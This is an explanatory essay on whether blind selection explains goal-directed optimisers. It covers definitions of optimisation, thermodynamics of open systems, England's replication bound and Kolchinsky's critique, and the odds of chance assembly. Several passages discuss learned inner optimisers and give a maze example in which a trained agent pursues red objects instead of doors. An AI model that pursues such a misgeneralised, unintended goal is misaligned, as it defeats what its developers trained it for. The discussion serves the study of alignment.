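# Whether Blind Selection Explains How Goal-Directed Optimisers Arise

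## What has to be explained, and what "accident" and "blind" mean

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits spread because organisms with them leave more descendants than organisms without them. The process has no aims, but over a few billion years it has produced animals that hunt, build nests and, in the case of humans, plan decades ahead. Philosophers of biology have long asked how something without aims could produce things with aims. The question now matters in engineering too, because companies make artificial intelligence (AI) systems by a procedure somewhat like selection. A computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program in whatever direction improves a score, and nobody writes the resulting behaviour by hand.

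The standard view is that selection is enough to explain how goal-directed organisms arise. Variants that happen to steer their surroundings slightly better leave more copies, those copies vary in turn, and over many rounds the mechanisms for steering build up. A rival view about AI holds that no such process produces goals. On this view, a capable goal-directed AI would need a model of the world, a stored objective, a way of searching for plans and a way of acting on them, all working together. Such a system would be an accidental cluster, meaning a set of parts that fell into a working arrangement by luck. This view is somewhat plausible because most arrangements of parts do nothing useful, and training rewards good outputs, which a system might well produce without a stored objective.

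People can draw two different conclusions from the view that such a system could arise only by luck. The reassuring one is that such a system is perhaps too unlikely to expect. The other is that if one did arise, its goal would also be a matter of luck, with no connection to what its makers wanted or even to what they rewarded.

Both conclusions are easily confused with similar published arguments. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich report an argument by Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun that AI systems need not acquire human-like drives for dominance, because natural selection did not make them. That argument depends on the absence of one particular cause, not on long odds. The arbitrary-goal conclusion resembles the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes goal-directed agents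 as "as tractable as their goals", meaning roughly that an odd goal does not in itself make an agent harder to build. This is a claim about which agents could exist, not about which goals a real process tends to produce. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, relies on this distinction. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but disputes that training, competition and self-modification would leave a system attached to a petty goal of "contingent, accidental origin". Anyone who expects arbitrary goals therefore needs a further premise about how goals come about, and the accidental-cluster view assumes that they come about by luck.

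There are possible explanations for goal-directed optimisers other than luck. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* names two processes that could make an AI's preferences more consistent while creating it: explicit design, and selection procedures aimed at success.

### What counts as an optimiser

"Goal" is a vague term, so it helps to begin with behaviour that an observer can check from outside. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from any starting point in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when disturbed on the way. One of his examples is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess, works out which direction reduces the error, takes a small step that way and repeats. (This method, gradient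 descent, is also the usual way to train AI systems.) Overwriting the guess mid-run only delays the answer, whereas similar interference would make most software crash or return nonsense.

A ball in a valley also meets the definition, though weakly. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes and rolls back after a push, but it won't reach the bottom if there is a barrier across the slope or if something turns the ball into a cube. A tree meets the definition much more strongly, because it grows towards full size from a seed or a sapling and sprouts another trunk if someone saws through the first. Adding a robot with the task of getting the ball to the bottom of the valley makes that system withstand more kinds of disturbance, since the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also adds new weak points. One flipped bit in its memory may stop it altogether, and reversing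 a sign in its code may make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint uses "retargetability" to mean how easily a small change like this can give a system a different target. The ball has almost none, and giving a tree a different target, such as leaves of another shape, would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

Many things fail the test. If someone nudges one of several moving billiard balls, they all come to rest somewhere else, and a satellite that is pushed stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but water that has escaped does not tend to go back in. Flint sees a continuous gradient of robustness between the ball and the robot. He also prefers to speak of whole systems, because a tree can't be divided into a part that steers and a part that is steered. Where a separate part does the steering, as with the robot, it is convenient to call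 that part an "optimiser", meaning a system that brings its surroundings into a small set of outcomes from many different starting points.

None of this requires anything inside the system that could be called a goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The bottle cap fails this test too, but for a different reason, because only its human designer did any searching. The two definitions classify the tree differently. It easily passes Flint's test, but Hubinger and colleagues say that plants only carry out heuristics that evolution selected beforehand. They contrast plants with human brains, which also run their own searches, and say this is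 why humans can do things that are new to evolution, such as building computers.

An inner optimiser is a product of selection or training that represents outcomes and searches for ways to reach them. Hubinger and colleagues call an inner optimiser that arises in machine learning a mesa-optimiser. They are somewhat unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent goal, so the boundary of the category may change. The difference between a tree and a human still matters for the rest of this report, because a complete explanation of robust outward behaviour could leave inner goals unexplained.

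### Measuring an improbable result

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a scale for how improbable an outcome is. We rank all possible outcomes from worst to best, count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and compare that count with the total. If $n$ of $N$ equally likely outcomes are at least as good, the result shows $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of optimisation.

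Ten switches, each either on or off, have 1,024 possible settings. A process that turns all ten on has hit one setting in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If it turns on only nine, eleven settings are at least as good (the one with all ten on and the ten with a single switch off), and the figure drops to about 6.5 bits. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of how many random draws it would take, on average, to match or beat the result.

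The measure needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, describes this as a default distribution, meaning what one believes would happen if the system did nothing or took some default action. One reader of the original essay objected that the measure ignores how many attempts a process made. A million random draws will typically turn up a one-in-a-million result, worth about 20 bits, and an engineer who gets the same result at the first attempt scores the same 20 bits. Each doubling of the number of draws adds about one bit to the score expected from chance alone. So one cannot tell from a finished object's score alone whether chance, selection or design produced it; one also has to know how many draws chance had. Another reader pointed out that if every optimiser under consideration would reach at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against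 the presence of an optimiser, however unlikely the result looks at first.

Optimisers must also obey the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, except for tiny fluctuations. Entropy is, roughly, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe of a system. Forcing a switch to "on" regardless of its earlier position removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch, and Yudkowsky notes that this bit must go somewhere else, for instance as a photon of waste heat. A system that keeps doing this must be open, meaning that it exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings and can therefore export entropy. Flint accepts that if any of his own examples were sealed in a chamber for long enough, the power would run out, the materials would decay, and a uniform gas would fill the space.

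### Three meanings of "accident"

Hopster (2017), in *Evolutionary chance and contingency*, cites a count of seven senses of "chance" in evolutionary biology alone, and observes that the word often gets its meaning from what it excludes, whether cause, design, necessity or purpose. The related word "accident" works the same way, and three of its meanings are relevant to goal-directed systems.

In the strictest sense, an accident is chance assembly, in which independent random draws produce a structure and nothing preserves partial successes. Yudkowsky's example is shuffling all the letters of a book, reading the result, and shuffling all of them again. He remarks that it would take far more than a trillion shuffles to produce a play of Shakespeare's quality.

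A by-product is an accident of another kind, a trait that comes along with what selection favoured. Blood is red because selection favoured haemoglobin for carrying oxygen, and haemoglobin happens to be red. By-products can also arise in training a neural network, which is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve a score. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The score depends only on reaching doors, but because red and doors always go together in training, the agent might learn to head for red things. In a new maze with blue doors, it would then travel competently to a red object that isn't a door.

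Most often, perhaps, people call something an accident when they mean an unintended outcome, a result that no person aimed at. Every wild organism is an accident in this sense. Hubinger and colleagues use the phrase "unintended optimization" for the possibility that a trained system ends up running a powerful search although its programmers never meant it to. The LessWrong post *Accidental Optimizers* supplies a homely illustration. Take a pool of young academics, each with some more or less random way of working, and look at the ones who later get permanent posts. They will tend to be people who gather citations and collaborate with well-known colleagues, whether or not they ever set out to do so. The post sorts agents by two questions, whether they intend to optimise some criterion and whether they in fact do, and gives the name "accidental optimizer" to those that succeed without intending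 to. It suggests a change of setting as a test: an AI that survived training on one video game by luckily fitting its rules may fail at another. (A reader replied, fairly enough, that the verdict then depends on how wide a range of settings the observer chooses to count.)

Each professor may well have picked up the winning habit by luck, but the make-up of the group with permanent posts is not a matter of luck. Hopster similarly distinguishes a chancy process from a chancy outcome in evolution as a whole.

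The accidental-cluster view needs "accident" to mean chance assembly, because the looser meanings, "unintended" and "by-product", don't support it. Even if nobody intended a system to have goals, selection may have made that result likely. A by-product isn't arbitrary either. The agent that seeks red things has a goal its makers would not want, but anyone who knew that all the training doors were red could have predicted it.

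### Three meanings of "blind"

Biologists who call variation blind mean that it has no bias towards benefit. Kronfeldner (2009), in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited*, gives a precise version, taken from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Let $u$ be the probability that gene variant A mutates into variant a, and $v$ the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if $u$ is greater than $v$ because a has the higher fitness, where fitness is the expected rate at which a variant leaves copies in a given environment. Otherwise it is undirected. Ultraviolet light raises the mutation rate at some places in a genome, and some mutations are much more common than their reversals, but both cases count as undirected as long as usefulness is not the cause. Blind variants therefore need not be equally likely, and a helpful mutation may happen to be a common one.

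Blindness can also mean a lack of foresight. In Kronfeldner's example, a half-wing prevents an arm from ever appearing in its place, but that future loss has no effect on natural selection when wings begin to be advantageous. Animal breeders do look ahead, and Boudry and Friederich rest much of their case on this contrast. Domestication meets the minimal conditions for natural selection (individuals vary, the differences affect reproduction, and offspring inherit them), but people can select for docility because they want docile animals later. The mutations behind the docility may still have been as undirected as any in the wild.

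Finally, a process may be blind in that nothing in it represents a goal. A population of bacteria, for example, contains no record of the outcome "more bacteria". A thermostat does represent a goal, because it stores its target temperature, but it has no foresight.

Blind selection is a process in which some variants survive or are copied more than others, and which represents no goal and does not look ahead. In biology it usually acts on undirected mutations, but Kronfeldner points out that selection can still operate when variation is somewhat biased towards the useful. It would have no role only if the bias were complete. Selection also needs something that persists through copying. The basic case is a replicator, a structure that causes copies of itself to form and whose copying errors are copied in turn.

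Whether blind selection explains goal-directed systems involves three questions, and answering one may not help answer the next. Can blind selection produce functional structure that random draws would almost never yield? If so, does it also explain why some of that structure represents outcomes and searches for ways to reach them, when a tree survives without doing either? If it explains that too, has it explained purpose, or only the existence of things that behave as though they had a purpose?

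## How order can grow in one place while total entropy rises

When a bacterium divides, amino acids that were drifting freely in the surrounding broth end up locked into proteins. They have far fewer possible arrangements than before, so their entropy has fallen. Changes like this, even repeated over billions of years, don't break the second law of thermodynamics, because the law forbids a fall in total entropy only in an isolated system, and bacteria and the Earth are both open systems. This answers the opponents of evolution who argue otherwise, but it doesn't explain how large a decrease the law allows, or whether anything in physics favours structures that do something useful over structures that don't.

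### The balance for an open system

In exact terms, entropy is $S = k \ln \Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the number of compatible microscopic arrangements and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin. Heat $Q$ that crosses a boundary at temperature $T$ carries entropy $Q/T$ with it, so the same quantity of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. The chemist Ilya Prigogine split the change in an open system's entropy into two parts, in a notation that *Variational principles for dissipative continua* (2026) still uses:

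$$dS = d_iS + d_eS, \qquad d_iS \ge 0$$

The first part, $d_iS$, is the entropy that processes inside the system produce, and by the second law it is never negative. The second part, $d_eS$, is the entropy that heat and matter carry across the boundary, and it can be positive or negative. If the system exports more entropy than it produces, its own entropy falls.

When a gram of water freezes at 273 K, it gives up about 334 joules of heat and loses about 1.22 J/K of entropy. If the surrounding air is at 263 K, that heat raises the air's entropy by about 1.27 J/K. The water has become an orderly crystal, and total entropy has risen by about 0.05 J/K.

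A steady flow of heat can also hold a system's entropy down. Mandrysz and Mielczarek (2017), in *The Top-Down Complexity*, consider a small system between a heater and a cooler. Suppose 1,000 joules of heat enter the system each second at 400 K and leave at 300 K. The system's energy stays the same, but each second the heat brings in 2.5 J/K of entropy and carries away 3.33 J/K. Processes inside the system can therefore produce the difference, 0.83 J/K each second, without raising the system's entropy. In the paper's model, turning on the flow lowers the system's entropy to a new minimum, where it stays for as long as the flow lasts.

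Erwin Schrödinger was describing this export when he wrote in *What Is Life?* (1944) that an organism feeds on "negative entropy". The phrase means that $d_eS$ is negative, because what comes in carries less entropy than what goes out. It is a little misleading, since no food has an entropy below zero. Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an animal cell, which takes in glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat. The atoms in glucose are ordered within a large molecule, while the smaller molecules that leave can be arranged in many more ways. Taking in energy helps the cell only if the energy leaves in a more disordered form.

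### The Earth's entropy budget

The Earth absorbs about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ watts of sunlight and radiates almost exactly the same power back into space. It gains almost no energy, but the energy arrives from a source at about 5,800 K and leaves at roughly 300 K. Bunn (2009), in *Evolution and the second law of thermodynamics*, applies the second law to the Earth, the Sun and the radiation leaving both. In this system, entropy production happens when the Earth absorbs sunlight:

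$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{P}{T_{\text{Earth}}} - \frac{P}{T_{\text{Sun}}} \approx \frac{1.2 \times 10^{17}\ \text{W}}{300\ \text{K}} = 4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{J/K per second}$$

Bunn drops the Sun's term because it is only about 5 percent of the Earth's. Mandrysz and Mielczarek count photons, and estimate that each photon of sunlight leads to about 20 outgoing infrared photons. Since all photons carry roughly the same entropy, the outgoing radiation carries about 20 times as much entropy as the incoming sunlight. Lineweaver and Egan (2008), in *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics*, trace the contrast between the hot Sun and cold space to gravity. When gas collapses into a star, the heat it gives off raises entropy elsewhere by more than the collapse lowers the entropy of the gas.

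To estimate the entropy decrease that evolution needs, Styer (2008), in *Entropy and Evolution*, assumed that each organism is 1,000 times "more improbable" than the corresponding organism a century earlier, meaning that 1,000 times fewer microscopic arrangements are compatible with it. According to *Entropy and evolution* (2008), a Panda's Thumb blog post about the paper, this gives a decrease of 302 J/K per second for the whole planet, about a trillion times less than the entropy throughput from sunlight.

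Bunn agrees with the conclusion but thinks the factor of 1,000 is much too small. He considers the bacterium *E. coli*, which contains about 4 million protein molecules with an average of 300 amino acids each. Fixing one free amino acid in its place in a chain reduces the number of available arrangements at least tenfold, so building one protein reduces it by a factor of about $10^{299}$. For all the proteins in the cell, the factor is about $10^{10^9}$. Spread over the 40 million centuries of life's history, that is a factor of $10^{25}$ per century, and it counts only protein assembly.

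Bunn therefore replaces the guess with an upper limit. He imagines a dead Earth on which every atom now in living things is in the atmosphere, as part of some simple gas. He supposes that making the living Earth requires putting each atom into its exact present quantum state, which gives all living matter an entropy of zero. Even with a generous estimate of the amount of living matter, the entropy difference between the two Earths is below $10^{44}k$. Absorbed sunlight produces $3 \times 10^{37}k$ of entropy each second, so it offsets the whole decrease in about $10^7$ seconds, which is less than a year.

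*Evolution and Earth's Entropy* (Klauber, 2009) spreads Bunn's limit over the age of the Earth and gets about $10^4$ J/K per second, still about 40 billion times less than sunlight provides. Klauber adds that the Earth, taken alone, is also an open system that exports entropy. The surface takes in heat during warm days and loses about the same amount during cooler nights. For a 5 °C difference between day and night, he estimates a net export of about 2 percent of the total throughput, before subtracting the entropy produced by winds, weather and other processes on Earth.

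Some physicists object to this kind of calculation. *Can entropy be defined for, and the Second Law applied to living systems?* (2017) calls the identification of entropy with disorder "totally unfounded" and finds no connection between evolution and the growth of entropy. On this view, the supposed conflict with the second law never arises, so no calculation is needed. The objection weakens Styer's estimate more than Bunn's limit, because Styer's estimate depends on how improbable evolution has made each organism, while Bunn's limit assigns zero entropy to living matter however organised it is. Bunn still assumes, though, that living matter has a definite entropy.

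### Dissipative structures

The budget allows order to form but doesn't guarantee it. Prigogine studied patterns that arise and persist because energy keeps flowing through them, and called them dissipative structures. *Dissipative Learning* (2026) lists four conditions from his theory: the system must be open, be far from equilibrium, export entropy, and contain feedback that amplifies small fluctuations.

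The standard example is a thin layer of liquid on a hot plate. If the plate is only slightly warmer than the surface, heat passes upwards by conduction and the liquid stays still. Above a certain temperature difference, a patch of warm liquid that happens to drift upwards remains lighter than what surrounds it and keeps rising, while cooler liquid sinks to take its place. The whole layer soon turns over in a regular pattern of rolls, called Bénard cells. Hurricanes, which run on heat from the ocean, belong to the same class, and so do living organisms. (A Bénard cell also evens out the temperature difference that drives it, which is one reason the anthropologist Terrence Deacon doubts that such structures are good models of life.)

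The liquid starts to roll because of buoyancy, and Mandrysz and Mielczarek warn against saying that it does so in order to move heat faster. They connect that reading with the principle of maximum entropy production, a proposal that systems far from equilibrium tend towards the state that produces entropy fastest. If the principle held generally, physics might favour some structures over others. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026), which is sympathetic to the idea, still describes it as neither well understood nor widely accepted, partly because precise and reproducible experiments are lacking. *Variational principles for dissipative continua* finds that whether a system maximises dissipation depends on how energy enters it. A system at constant temperature that relaxes with no outside work does so in a certain sense, but no such rule holds for one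 that an outside agent drives at fixed rates. Because the principle depends on how a system is driven, it can't be a general explanation of why living things exist.

### The cost of erasing a bit and of reaching a goal

Goal-directed behaviour needs an export of entropy too, and computer memory illustrates why. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, removes one bit of uncertainty, which is $k \ln 2$ of entropy. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that at least this much entropy must go into the surroundings, which means releasing at least $kT \ln 2$ of heat, or about $2.9 \times 10^{-21}$ joules per bit at a room temperature of 300 K.

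Setting all ten switches from the previous section to on, whatever their earlier positions, takes at least ten times this much energy, or $2.9 \times 10^{-20}$ joules. The minimum would be the same for any other fixed pattern, including a useless one.

Samengo applies the same reasoning to goals. A goal-directed system reaches its goal from many different starting states, as when a self-driving car gets to the same car park from anywhere in a city. Its behaviour is a many-to-one map, which shrinks the set of possible states and so lowers the entropy of the variables that describe the system. But the underlying laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the final state of everything would be enough to work out the initial state. The information about where the car started must therefore have moved into something those variables don't describe, such as the car's memory, its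 exhaust or the motion of air molecules. To reach its goal repeatedly, the system needs a steady supply of order and somewhere to put the waste.

Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that works a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, until all the gas is on the left. An observer who watched only the gas would see it end up there from any initial arrangement, and could reasonably describe it as trying to shrink. But the demon has to record where each molecule was. With a large enough blank memory it can do this using almost no energy, but erasing the records takes at least Landauer's minimum of $kT \ln 2$ per bit. (Samengo gives this as $kT$, without the factor $\ln 2$, which is about 0.69.) For a mole of gas at 300 K, the demon must store about $6 \times 10^{23}$ bits, and erasing them releases at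 least 1,700 joules of heat. A piston needs at least that much work to compress the gas to half its volume at constant temperature, so the demon saves no energy.

Whether entropy falls therefore depends on where one draws the boundary. The gas alone loses entropy, but the gas, the demon and its memory taken together do not. Samengo thinks agents in general depend on the boundary in the same way. A plant seems to build itself up every spring because people count the growing part as the plant and leave out the dirt it drops in autumn. Selection, which concentrates a population on a few variants, seems to improve a species partly because people no longer count the unsuccessful members once they have died. She concludes that purposeful agents exist only as constructions of observers.

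The first part of the argument, that a system which reliably reaches one outcome must export information, is hard to dispute. The conclusion about observers goes further than it needs to. Observers choose the boundary, but they can't then choose whether the entropy inside it falls. Samengo partly concedes this when she says that the merits are shared, and that people ascribe a purpose only where it helps them predict. If the demon sometimes stopped working, someone who believed that the gas wanted to shrink would make bad predictions during those periods.

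She also claims the converse, that an observer could ascribe some goal to any system whose entropy falls. By that standard, freezing water has the goal of becoming ice. An optimiser must export entropy, but crystals also export entropy as they form, so this isn't enough to make a system an optimiser.

### England's bound on self-replication

Selection acts on things that copy themselves, so one might hope that physics restricts copying in some more informative way. The physicist Jeremy England proposed such a restriction. His starting point is a rule about single microscopic arrangements in contact with surroundings at a fixed temperature. If a change from arrangement $i$ to arrangement $j$ releases heat $Q$, then

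$$\frac{\pi(i \to j)}{\pi(j \to i)} = e^{Q/kT}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of the change within a given time. The more heat a change releases, the less likely its exact reversal is.

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extends the rule to large collections of arrangements. Let I be all the arrangements that contain one replicator and II all those that contain two. Averaging over the paths from I to II turns the equation into an inequality, because different paths release different amounts of heat:

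$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln \frac{\pi(\text{I} \to \text{II})}{\pi(\text{II} \to \text{I})}$$

Here $\Delta s_{\text{tot}}$ is the total entropy produced, in units of $k$, counting both the replicator's container and the surroundings. Now suppose each replicator makes copies at a rate $g$ and falls apart at a rate $\delta$. In a short time $dt$, the probability of a copy is $g\,dt$ and the probability that a new copy falls apart is $\delta\,dt$, so

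$$\Delta s_{\text{tot}} \ge \ln \frac{g}{\delta}$$

A population can grow only if $g$ is larger than $\delta$, so growth always produces entropy. A smaller $\delta$ raises the minimum, which seems to imply that copying a more durable molecule at the same speed requires producing more entropy. England considers an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour and takes about four years to break down in water. He puts the minimum heat at about 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts for about 30 million years. Copying it by the same reaction at the same speed would need at least 16 kilocalories per mole, which is more than the reaction supplies. England connects this with the older idea that RNA came before DNA.

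England also estimated the minimum heat that *E. coli* must release to divide. The reverse of division would be for one of the two cells to turn back into the food that formed it. England assumes that this is even less likely than the spontaneous breaking of all the cell's 1.6 billion peptide bonds (the links between amino acids in proteins), each of which lasts about 600 years on average. For a division time of 20 minutes, this gives a minimum of about 42 $kT$ of heat per peptide bond. A dividing cell releases about 220 $kT$ per bond, less than six times the minimum. The result is quite sensitive to the method, since England's 2012 preprint, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, gave a minimum of about 75 $kT$ and a ratio below three. England also points out that the second law may not be what limits the bacterium's growth. His bound might allow it to grow much faster for the same heat,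 and slow steps in its chemistry are probably the tighter limit.

Other physicists have examined England's derivation. *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives the basic relation with deterministic laws instead of random ones. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports that some people consider his generalised second law unnecessary, because Prigogine's balance of entropy production and exchange already covers open systems.

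### Kolchinsky's criticism

A more damaging objection concerns $\delta$. The derivation requires it to be the rate at which a replicator turns back into exactly the ingredients it was made from, because only then is decay the reverse of the growth process. Kolchinsky (2024) argues in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* that no replicator can both grow and decay in this way at fixed rates per individual.

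His simplest argument extends England's bound to a population of $n$ replicators. Leaving aside a term for how crowded the solution is, making one more replicator must then produce at least $\ln(g/\delta) + \ln n$ of entropy. This minimum rises without limit as the population grows, but making one replicator produces a fixed, finite amount of entropy, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

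A molecule X might copy itself from an ingredient A, so that X + A becomes 2X. The exact reverse reaction needs two X molecules to meet, so its rate is proportional to the square of the population, whereas England's equation makes it proportional to the population itself. The equation's rate would fit single X molecules turning directly back into A. But if X decayed mainly that way, thermodynamics would require it to form mainly from A without help from existing copies, and X would then not be a replicator.

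Real replicators avoid the contradiction by breaking down into something else. RNA in water decays into a waste molecule that lacks the energy-rich chemical group of the original ingredient, and bacteria die without turning back into sugar and oxygen. This decay is a separate process from copying, and no general law connects the two rates. England used breakdown into waste for his numerical examples, assuming that exact reversal is even slower. Kolchinsky replies that this assumption can be false. In a solution with enough pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying, reversal can take about a minute per unit of the RNA chain, compared with about four years for breakdown by water.

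Where the assumption does hold, the bound may be too weak to matter. About 5 in 10,000 *E. coli* cells die per generation. With this figure for $\delta$, the minimum from England's inequality is 7.6 units of entropy for making a bacterium. That is less than the roughly 20 units produced by splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's usual energy carrier. The amount implied by England's own data is about 330 billion units, more than 40 billion times the minimum.

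Kolchinsky accepts England's general framework, and the inequality for transitions between I and II still holds. The *E. coli* comparison can also hold as an estimate for the single event of one cell becoming two, provided that exact reversal is less likely than the breaking of every peptide bond, though Kolchinsky is wary of intuitions about events this improbable. But a replicator's growth and death rates do not in general set its minimum dissipation, so the claim that fragile replicators can be copied with less dissipation does not hold in general either.

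A different bound may be more useful for studying evolution. *Thermodynamics of Darwinian selection in molecular replicators* (2021) treats replicators in a vessel with steady inflow and outflow, and relates the energy they dissipate to their fitness and the dilution rate. In England's case, the population grows exponentially and unchecked, so faster variants never crowd out slower ones and there is no selection.

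### Dissipative adaptation

England and two colleagues also made a bolder proposal, that physics might favour well-adapted structures even where nothing copies itself. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, consider a large collection of particles in contact with a heat bath, while some changing outside force does work on them. Starting from I, the particles might end up in either of two outcomes, II or III. Subject to some simplifying assumptions, the relative chances are

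$$\ln \frac{\pi(\text{I} \to \text{II})}{\pi(\text{I} \to \text{III})} = \Delta \ln \Omega + \Delta \ln \pi_{\text{rev}} + \Delta \Psi - \Delta \Phi$$

where each $\Delta$ is the value for II minus the value for III. The first term favours outcomes with more possible arrangements, as in ordinary thermodynamics. The second favours outcomes that are easy to get back from, because a low barrier is easy to cross in both directions. $\Psi$ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, and $\Phi$ corrects for how much that heat varies. With the first two terms equal, particles are more likely to end up in states that formed by reliably absorbing work and releasing it as heat.

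One can picture a particle in a landscape of hills and valleys, pushed by a rhythmic outside force. Random jostling would almost never carry it over a high hill, but if its valley suits the rhythm of the force, it may absorb enough energy to cross. It then gives up that energy as heat, and if the new valley suits the rhythm less well, the particle is unlikely to go back. Over time, the arrangement comes to reflect the force that has been acting on it. England called the process dissipative adaptation because of this resemblance to adaptation.

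The weak point is the condition that the first two terms are equal. Perunov and colleagues admit that calculating the second requires the rates of all possible transitions, and that someone who knew those could run a complete simulation instead. The evidence so far is limited. *Energetics of self-organization in a dissipative two-site quantum system* (2025) states that experiments on self-organising biomolecules have confirmed a relation of this type, and finds a quantum version in a model loosely based on the molecules that gather light in photosynthesis. *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism* (2026) still calls dissipative adaptation a hypothesis. It finds a generalised form in a model of one quantum particle with two places to settle, but leaves open whether absorbed work predicts where the particle spends its time in the long run.

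The hypothesis, even if widely true, concerns how much energy a structure absorbed and released while forming, not whether the structure can steer anything. A heap of particles might fit its driving force very well and still be unable to find food, repair damage or return to its course after a disturbance.

### What thermodynamics leaves undecided

A flame, a crystal and a bacterium all satisfy the second law. The flame lasts only while fuel and oxygen flow into it. The crystal gave off heat as it formed and now needs no flow of energy or matter to last. The bacterium takes in food, gives off heat and waste, and leaves a copy of itself. All three can exist away from equilibrium. In a sealed box that has reached equilibrium, there can be no flame or living bacterium, but a crystal such as ice can last indefinitely if the box is cold enough.

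Inside the bacterium, too, Bunn's factor of $10^{299}$ for building a protein depends on the number of amino acids in the chain, not on their sequence. By that measure, building an enzyme that digests sugar lowers entropy as much as building a useless chain of the same length, and the entropy increase from sunlight offsets either one many times over. Thermodynamics therefore can't explain why cells are full of useful chains rather than useless ones.

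## What chance alone can assemble

Thermodynamics permits both useful and useless protein chains, so the useful ones may have formed by chance alone, with nothing to preserve partial successes. Whether this is plausible depends on how rare useful chains are and how many attempts there has been time for.

### How many draws a result needs

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of all equally likely outcomes is good enough. A result of $k$ bits is one for which $p = 2^{-k}$. If the draws are independent, the chance that the first success comes on draw $m$ is $(1-p)^{m-1}p$. The average value of $m$ is then

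$$\sum_{m=1}^{\infty} m\,(1-p)^{m-1}p = \frac{1}{p} = 2^k$$

so a result of $k$ bits takes about $2^k$ draws. Luck can shorten the wait, though not by much. The chance of at least one success in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$, or roughly $1-e^{-n/2^k}$. With $2^k$ draws this is about 63 percent, with three times as many it is 95 percent, and with a thousandth as many it is about one in a thousand.

A 40-bit result takes about 1.1 trillion draws, which is a lot but not impossible. A 1,000-bit result takes about $10^{301}$. The observable universe contains about $10^{80}$ atoms. If every atom had made $10^{15}$ draws a second for $10^{18}$ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, the total would be $10^{113}$ draws, enough for about 375 bits. The chance of a 1,000-bit result among them would be about 1 in $10^{188}$.

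Life on Earth has had far fewer attempts. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever existed. If each had been an independent random genome, we would expect the best to reach between 100 and 133 bits. Baum made the estimate to argue that evolution could not have searched the possible genomes by brute force.

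### The Era of Accidents

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to the history of the universe in "The First World Takeover", an essay in the collected debate by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues. He calls the roughly nine billion years before the first replicator the "Era of Accidents". How common something was in that period depended on how likely it was to form by accident and how long it then lasted. Stars were plentiful because they last a long time. But a star that burned longer than its neighbours did not make the next star to form any more likely to share the features that made it last. Yudkowsky concludes that finding anything with 40 bits of optimisation would have required looking through a trillion samples, and that one wouldn't have expected to find 1,000 bits of functional complexity anywhere in the universe.

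He then imagines a first replicator with one chance in $10^{30}$ of forming, which makes it a result of about 100 bits. (How a replicator might form is a separate question, and the answer need not be a single lucky draw.) If it forms and makes 10 billion copies of itself, the chance of finding this pattern in a random pick from the tidal pools of every planet that has them rises from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-20}$, so copying accounts for about 33 of the 100 bits.

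If all the copies were perfect, the pool would fill up with one pattern and nothing further would happen. Yudkowsky thinks the errors matter much more than the number of copies. A faulty copy is close to a pattern that already works, whereas a random molecule could have any possible pattern. Some faulty copies are better at copying themselves, so they become more common and produce faulty copies of their own. To show how little quantity matters, he imagines destroying several tons of early replicators and replacing them with a few dozen modern cells. There would be less living matter, but evolution would have jumped ahead by billions of years.

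One reader of the essay objected that inanimate processes optimise too. Lightning takes a short path to the ground, streams take short paths from the mountains to the sea, and cracks spread where a material is weakest. The reader therefore rejected the description of the lifeless universe as a series of blind draws.

The objection is right about the draws. A stream runs downhill all the way, which a line drawn at random across a map of a mountain range would almost never do. Compared with random lines, the stream shows a great many bits of optimisation, yet it formed without a replicator. The $2^k$ rule therefore works only if $p$ is the probability that the actual physical process gives the result. Counting arrangements gives the right $p$ only if the process makes them all equally likely.

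However, this doesn't help much with other kinds of function. Gravity pulls a stream downhill at every point along its way, but nothing comparable pulls amino acids into the order that makes an enzyme for digesting sugar. A stream also deepens its own channel, which is a kind of memory, but a stream on the next mountain doesn't start with a copy of it.

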